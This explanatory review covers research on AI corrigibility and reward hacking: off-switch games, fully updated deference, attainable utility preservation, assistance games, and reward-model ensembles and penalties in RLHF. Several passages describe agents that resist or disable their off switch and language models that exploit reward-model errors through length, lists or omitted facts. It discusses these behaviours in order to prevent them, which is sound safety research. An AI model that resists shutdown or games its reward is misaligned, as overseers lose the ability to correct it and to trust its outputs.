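Russell's claim that an uncertain robot has an incentive to let people switch it off comes from a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the model, a robot wants what is best for a human but is unsure how good a particular action is. It can act at once without consulting the human, it can propose the action and let the human either approve it or press the off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

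Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%, and the human knows which. The robot calculates:

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because the human presses the off switch only when the action would do harm. A switch pressed at random would have no such benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

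If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. Deferring stops being the better option once the human errs 40% of the time. In general, if the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad should defer only to someone whose error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that has learned enough to be 99% sure will therefore defer only to people who are wrong less than 1% of the time. The robot keeps deferring for longer when the possible loss is larger. If the bad outcome were worth −500, the same robot would defer to anyone who erred less than about a third of the time.

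Some confident robots should ignore their off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler turn it off. Designers can preserve deference by making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

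Later versions of the game relax its assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and uncertainty may not be enough.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one. But giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. Suppose an AI knows which of two jobs it is considering, while the human knows only the conditions. The table gives the value of each job under each of the three conditions, and all six combinations are equally likely.

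| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | +3 | +10 | −20 |
| Job B | +6 | −6 | +1 |

If the human can recognise condition 1 but can't tell the other two apart, the human's best rule is to approve proposals only in condition 1. The AI then does better by asking about both jobs than by acting alone. If the human learns to recognise condition 2 as well, proposals in that condition look good on average, because job A gains more than job B loses. Asking about job B then has an average value of 0, while doing it without asking has an average value of 0.33, so the AI does best by asking about job A and doing job B without asking.

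All these results concern a robot that learns about the action only from the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, study the question on its own and then decide.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky calls this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent considers three objectives equally likely and believes that people know which one is correct. It is more capable than they are, and it can learn the answer by watching them. Its options might have these expected scores:

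| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Maximise the mixture now | 0.40 |
| Let people switch it off and pursue the objective themselves | 0.70 |
| Learn the objective from people, then maximise it | 0.95 |

If the agent had only the first two options, it would accept being switched off. But it prefers the third because, once it knows what people know, it gains nothing by deferring to them. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

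The agent accepts shutdown in this example only because it believes that what people do serves the correct objective. This belief makes their behaviour evidence about which objective is correct, and the agent can learn from it. Designers might try to prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn the objective by watching people. But if nothing it could observe would bear on the question, it would learn nothing from people's attempts to stop it, and it would maximise the average of the possible objectives. Whether the agent resolves its uncertainty or averages over it, it ends up behaving as if it had a single fixed objective.

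This is harmless if that objective is what people want, but Yudkowsky doubts it would be. He also expects the agent to resist changes to its learning rule, as an ordinary agent would resist changes to its objective.

Ivan Vendrov replies that this argument conflates a faulty prior with a separate problem about deference. He assumes that the agent gives the true objective some probability from the start, as realizability requires. If the agent then concludes that shutdown would be bad for people, he argues, either it is right and they would be worse off switching it off, or it has made a mistake, which more capable agents should do less often. He concedes that developers may select AI systems more for effective action than for accurate beliefs, and that keeping those beliefs accurate could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

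A commenter objected that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the agent's own rule for learning values. If that rule is wrong, the agent can reason perfectly and still reach a conclusion that people would reject. In his reply, Vendrov assumed that this case does not arise. He acknowledged that he was setting it aside and that a suitable prior might be intractable to use.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the main lesson of the argument is that uncertainty doesn't make an agent accept correction after it has seen all the evidence. Designers still need a procedure that would learn the right values from unlimited data. Many researchers consider this very hard and hope to avoid it by building an agent that accepts correction, but Christiano concludes that they can't avoid it through uncertainty alone.

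The remaining disagreement is partly about timing. Christiano allows that someone could still be optimistic about uncertainty if it will be a long time before an agent has learned everything. He reports that Russell expects the problem to be hard in the limit but thinks cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that people always have a good enough model of human values for the systems they are using. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. Vendrov broadly agrees that uncertainty could buy time.

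Christiano also questions how much this kind of caution would achieve. An AI that had learned anything about people would have learned that they don't want to be killed, so he considers it very unlikely that realistic uncertainty about their wishes would lead it to kill everyone. If he is right, preserving that uncertainty does little to prevent the worst outcomes, because they would have other causes.

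### Mistakes that learning does not correct

An agent can also stop deferring long before it has seen all the evidence, if it starts with the wrong assumptions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed several examples. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

In the simplest case, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function, so that the agent values the bad outcome at +54. A faulty agent always takes the risky action, because it expects to gain at least 2 whatever the human wants.

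The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The most anyone can gain in the other cases is 2 points, so the human can't expect a positive result whatever instructions they give. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it.

If designers hard-code the agent to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then shut the agent down if it disobeys. This scores 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty agent can find a route on which nobody can press the switch, it takes that route. Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a correct agent switch itself off. Compensating the agent for exactly what it expects to lose is also fragile, since even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is then enough to make it do so.

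Carey says that an incorrect prior could cause the same problems with a trivial change to the examples. In the off-switch game, for instance, suppose the robot's action is harmful, but the robot starts out 99.9% sure that the action is good and believes that people err 5% of the time. When someone reaches for the switch, the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is harmful rises only from 0.1% to about 1.9%, so it concludes that the person is probably mistaken. Objections from three people who judged independently would raise the estimate to 87%.

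Whether people can correct a robot can also depend on how it interprets their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The human adds a block, then the robot adds the last one. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

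Suppose the human wants the first shape and places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the second shape would do the same half the time, so the move is only weak evidence for the first. A robot that initially gave the first shape a probability of 30% now gives it 46%. It still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top, which completes the wrong shape. A robot that begins more than two-thirds sure of the second shape will always do this, and the human has no move that prevents it.

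If the robot treats each placement as a deliberate signal, it reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top. A block at the side therefore makes it certain of the first shape, whatever it believed before. But someone who wanted the second shape and started at the side without thinking would get the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is still easier to control than one that doesn't read placements this way, because it responds more strongly to what people do. They tested the idea only on this small building task.

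### Keeping many objectives attainable

Designers can also try to make an agent cautious without relying on it to learn the right objective. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, in which an agent pursues its main reward but is penalized for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. These can be random and don't have to include the true objective.

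Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward that the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where R is the main reward, "nothing" means taking no action for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose that after doing nothing the agent could earn 10, 10 and 20 points under three auxiliary rewards. A shortcut that breaks a vase changes these to 4, 10 and 15. The total change is 11 out of 40, so if λ is 0.67 the penalty is about 0.18. The agent takes the shortcut only if it adds more than this to the main reward.

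The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue rewards. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown, because doing so makes it better able to pursue almost any reward. Penalizing gains also gives the agent less incentive to gather resources while it waits.

Turner and colleagues tested several agents in five small grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The planning agents had a perfect model of each world. The table shows whether each agent achieved the best outcome.

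| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling its off switch | No | No | Yes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a pallet from reaching a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A simpler version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, failed the off-switch test. It compared acting with doing nothing for just one step, after which it could still disable the switch. In a similar example with one auxiliary reward for staying on and a discount factor of 0.996, this comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, while a comparison that looks ahead to the shutdown gives 250.

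Turner and colleagues expected to need an enormous number of random auxiliary rewards if the ability to earn one was mostly unrelated to the ability to earn another, but five were enough. This is encouraging evidence that preserving an agent's ability to pursue many objectives can also preserve its ability to pursue an unknown one. However, each auxiliary reward gave a value to every state of a tiny world, so the rewards covered everything in it. In a larger world, designers would have to choose what the auxiliary rewards depend on, and could again leave something out.

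When the strength of the penalty, λ, was greater than 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing the task ended the episode and left it unable to earn any auxiliary reward. In his later thesis, Turner reports that the method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, without reducing performance on the main task. He doesn't claim to have found a reliable way to stop AI systems from seeking power.

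The thesis also describes the problem as a game in which the human reveals the objective only after the agent has started to act. Until then, the agent maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives, which gives it a reason to avoid damage that could lower its performance on the objective revealed later.

A different approach preserves the human's options instead of the agent's. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes training a writing or coding assistant to complete only the predictable parts of a text. Without inferring the person's goal, the assistant adds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then leaves the next decision to the person.

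### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings, with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant wasn't told which house a person wanted, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human and the assistant gained 1 point for each block that brought the building closer to the goal and lost 1 for each step away from it.

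A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because uncertainty made the assistant too cautious to be useful. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the human will do next. During training, the assistant searches through possible sequences of actions and uses these predictions to judge them.

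In tests with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or remove from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the human broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

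These results show that an assistant can act usefully while it is still unsure of the goal. They are weaker evidence about caution, because a misplaced block does little harm and anyone can remove it. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding a version of the standard method only for its own actions, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

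Researchers have since extended assistance games to language-model agents. According to *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), these agents often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and fail to recover from them, because they don't reliably track their uncertainty. Across three kinds of task, agents that kept an explicit record of the user's possible goals followed the user's preferences better.

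*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the logic of waiting to each question an assistant might ask. Its system, REVOIR, lists possible interpretations of a request and weights each one. It then simulates the answers a user might give and estimates how much each would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

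On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a system trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often answered immediately, as the theory predicts for reversible actions. Ordinary reasoning agents didn't adapt in this way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these agents asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

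## What experiments with learned rewards show

An agent's uncertainty can steer it away from a bad state only if it is high where the objective is wrong. Researchers can test this on language models, because developers routinely train a reward model to predict what people want and then train the language model to score well on it. Researchers can train several reward models on the same data, measure how much the reward models disagree, and check whether the disagreement grows as the language model's outputs get worse.

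### Training and optimising a reward model

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which one is better. A neural network then learns to give each response a score r such that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores 1 point more than response B, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. A 3-point lead corresponds to 95%. The network learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so its score for a very unusual response is an extrapolation.

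Developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model stays the same, and a larger N means more optimisation pressure. In reinforcement learning, developers change the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. They usually add the KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

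### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because asking people about every response at every stage of optimisation would be expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses for the proxies' scores and measured how the gold score changed.

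The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score fitted these formulas:

Best-of-N: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave better results. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. It describes a gradual decline. For example, if the gold score peaked at 100 samples, the formula implies that choosing from 60,000 would still keep 56% of the peak improvement.

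The fall in the gold score shows that the proxies' errors weren't both independent and normally distributed. The KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that skip the separate reward model and learn directly from people's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

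### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell below an earlier peak as they optimised the proxy harder.

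Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward are directions through this solid. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, an optimiser that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy will at first increase both. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

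Suppose the policies differ in only two quantities, x and y, each ranging from 0 to 1. The true reward is x − 0.3y and the proxy is x + 0.5y. An optimiser that starts with both at zero first raises x and y together.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| y reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. Designers choose an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and the optimiser stops once

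gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. In the example, the two rewards are 43 degrees apart and ‖R‖ is 1.12, so the threshold is 0.77. The proxy rises at a rate of 1.12 until x reaches its limit, and at 0.5 after that. The optimiser therefore stops at the second row, before the true reward falls.

This is a worst-case rule whose candidate objectives are all the rewards within θ of the proxy. The optimiser stops as soon as continuing could reduce any of them. If the true reward had been x + 0.3y, stopping at the second row would have given people 1.15 instead of 1.3. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

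The guarantee also requires the true reward to lie within the limit. If the designers in the example believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.38 and the optimiser would continue to the last row. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that a limit set too low can, in the worst case, do as much harm as having no rule. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or from a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

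### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble of reward models is a practical version of a set of candidate objectives. Developers train several models on the same comparisons but vary the random seed, which changes details such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The models are similarly accurate on familiar responses but can disagree on unfamiliar ones, and developers use this disagreement to measure uncertainty.

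*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models. The first takes the mean, which is what an agent maximises when it treats the candidate rewards as equally likely. The second takes the lowest score. The third takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance between the members' scores. The table applies these methods to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

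| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest score | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Fools one member | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Fools every member | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The response that only one ensemble member scores too high ranks above the ordinary response under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. The response that every member scores too high ranks first under all three rules.

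Like other worst-case rules, the lowest-score rule depends on each member's zero point, which training on comparisons does not determine. Researchers can reduce this problem by training each member to keep its scores close to zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

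score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, this variance penalty can be too harsh. The penalized score for the second response in the table is −0.8, lower than any member's score, while the full formula with β at 1 gives 0.7. With five members, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%.

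Uncertainty doesn't always lead to caution in this framework. If developers treat high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and then average over their uncertainty, the signs in the formula reverse, and uncertainty about a response's reward raises its score. The response that fools a single member would then score 4.4, the highest in the table. Hahami and colleagues therefore derive the cautious version from a worst case, in which an adversary chooses the reward distribution but is penalized for departing from the model's estimate.

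### Two tests of reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some experiments, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

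The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 samples. Selecting by the ensemble's lowest score or with a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, but selecting by the mean score still did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

The cautious rules also reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

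Coste and colleagues also found that optimisation changed how much the ensemble's members disagreed. When they trained the language model to maximise the ensemble's mean reward, the variance between members grew to 2.5 to 3 times its original level. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. In this setting, the ensemble could detect many of the responses that exploited its members' errors.

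Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They repeated pretraining, the initial training of their models, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The largest had 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

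On familiar data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. When they had to pick the best of 16 responses, however, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on the first two tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed made more similar mistakes, so ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better. For the largest reward models, best-of-N selection of Reddit summaries beat the original language model's summaries at these rates:

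| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

These gains didn't prevent every kind of reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in its reward. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with little information contains few errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the problem couldn't be detected by looking for disagreement among them.

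Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how an ensemble's members extrapolate. The members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small differences in training matter, but far from the training data they can all extend the same mistaken pattern. For example, the preferred Reddit summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and optimisation amplified this preference until the summaries were twice as long.

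The two studies probably differ partly because they measured true quality differently. A gold reward model is a language model trained on human ratings, so it may share some of the proxies' weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers. Researchers who treat its scores as the truth cannot detect the errors it shares with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared two automatic judges. The judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than the one not trained on them.

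They also trained each language model roughly to convergence and looked for specific recurring flaws in its outputs, which makes shared errors easier to find. Both studies support using an ensemble rather than a single reward model. But Eisenstein and colleagues provide better evidence about whether uncertainty is high where the objective is wrong, because they used human judgements and examined what the models wrote.

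### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every member gives a response 8 points, the response may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 with every member overrating it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, however many members the ensemble has.

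Suppose each of five members makes errors with a variance of 1, and the members don't otherwise differ consistently. The table shows how much of this variance appears as disagreement between them, which an agent can measure, and how much remains as error in their average.

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
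| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The ensemble members' disagreement and their hidden error always add up to 1, so as their errors become more similar, disagreement falls by exactly as much as hidden error rises. An agent that relies on disagreement therefore becomes more confident as its objective gets less reliable. Afrin and Shihab also describe an earlier study in which Gleave and Irving found that a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

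Designers therefore need an outside measure of quality. Noise in that measure looks exactly like an error shared by every ensemble member. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect by combining two outside measures with independent errors. They suggest pairing a program that checks answers with a judge from outside the ensemble.

Using evaluator models from different developers may not make their errors independent enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on the average judgement of four evaluators: itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first. With longer training, the evaluators' average score kept rising while accuracy fell. The experiment used the mean, so it doesn't show whether a more cautious rule would have done better.

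Averaging has theoretical support when ensemble members' errors are mostly independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the original model's outputs, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly an average over separate training runs improves with the number of runs.

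Limited compute restricts how different the members can be. To save compute, an ensemble can share most of one network and give each member its own final layer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three such layers reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. But these members also share the network's representation of the text, and Eisenstein and colleagues traced many of the errors that members have in common to that representation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than those that differed only in a final layer.

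### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A system can check whether a response resembles those it has seen before, instead of checking whether several reward models disagree. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers had previously added similar prediction errors to the reward to encourage agents to explore.

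Yu and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
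|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. In this experiment, uncertainty was often high where the reward was wrong, even with many samples. However, on the two tests for which the predictor had no training data, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. The reward model was unreliable there, so the results are better evidence for choosing typical answers than for combining reward with uncertainty.

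This kind of penalty applies directly to unusual states, whereas averaging over candidate objectives penalises states that score well under only a few of them. It can therefore catch a response that every reward model overrates, provided the response looks unusual. It also penalises new solutions that are correct, and it cannot detect a familiar kind of mistake.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead limit how far the whole distribution of selected responses moves from the original. They prove that ordinary best-of-N selection suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and that their method's performance doesn't get worse as N grows. Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative in practice, because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

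Weakening the preference for high-scoring actions helps only a little in some settings. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that generate several possible actions and use a learned verifier to choose between them. It tests picking at random from 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. A strong preference for high scores favoured overrated actions, while a weak one lost useful information from the verifier. No single strength of preference was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

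Finding the right amount of optimisation requires some knowledge of the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proxy score rises in all four cases, so it isn't enough on its own to identify which one is occurring.

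Standard tests of reward models may miss the errors that matter in best-of-N selection, which picks the response with the highest score. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), these tests average over ordinary responses, so a flaw too rare to affect the average can still determine which response is selected. The paper proposes a separate check on how reliable the highest scores are.

### Staying close to a reference model

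The most common safeguard in practice is a KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to a reference model but doesn't represent uncertainty about the objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reports that most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

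A penalty weak enough to let a model act on small differences in reward may offer little protection against large errors in the reward. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, and the better one earns 0.1 points more. For the trained model to choose it 99% of the time, the penalty's weight, β, must be about 0.022. At that setting, overrating a response by 3 points multiplies its likelihood relative to other responses by about 10⁶⁰. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a simple family of problems, in which a model can remain nearly optimal only if its penalty for leaving a fixed reference is weak.

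*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where some outputs became ten trillion times as likely, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore deter this change far more strongly than a KL penalty would.

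Developers can also make the penalty depend on uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises a model more for changing a response's probability when the reward model is less sure of that response's score. The model can then change more where the reward seems reliable. Like any method that relies on confidence estimates, this offers little protection when the reward model is confident but wrong, because the penalty is then light.

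Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pessimism's Paradox* that greater caution might even make later reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from the reference model. They then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of total reward hacking was 31 for the weakest penalty, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest.

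This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that strong penalties made the model's responses less varied and easier to exploit, but the measured randomness of its outputs was almost the same in all three versions. The gap between proxy and true performance was also negative for most of the training, which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation. The experiment does show that caution in one stage of training doesn't guarantee caution in the next.

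### Uncertainty during training

Recent methods try to better estimate how reliable a reward model's scores are. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out data to set the width of a prediction's error range. During reinforcement learning, the system generates several responses to each prompt and gives less weight to scores with wide ranges. The paper reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. However, standard conformal guarantees depend on new cases resembling the held-out data, and optimisation pushes a model towards cases that differ from it.

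Bayesian reward models estimate which network weights would fit the preference data about as well as the trained ones. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which accounting for this uncertainty reduced overoptimisation in best-of-N selection. Such methods may still be overconfident far from the data if all the plausible weights extrapolate similarly. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this concern about uncertainty estimates that don't account for distance from the training data.

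*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tests an agent that discounts a reward when disagreement is high either within an ensemble or among human raters. Reward hacking fell by 93.6% in simulated grid worlds, and the agent committed almost no safety violations even when up to 30% of the ratings were noisy. Disagreement among raters could reveal some mistakes that an ensemble misses, but only where people have rated something similar.

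Calibration also depends on how developers record preferences. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual training method records only the winner, so it treats a response that 51% of raters prefer the same as one that 99% prefer. Keeping the percentages would help the reward model learn where people are divided. The quality of uncertainty estimates also depends on the network's design and training, so *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing ensembles, Bayesian methods and other estimates.

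### From small experiments to frontier models

Most of the language models in these experiments were small. Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, Coste and colleagues one with 1.4 billion, and Yu and colleagues one with 3 billion. Sahoo and colleagues used one with 14 billion, but their reward models had only 1.7 billion each. The size of an improvement in these experiments is a poor predictor of how well the same method would work on a current frontier model.

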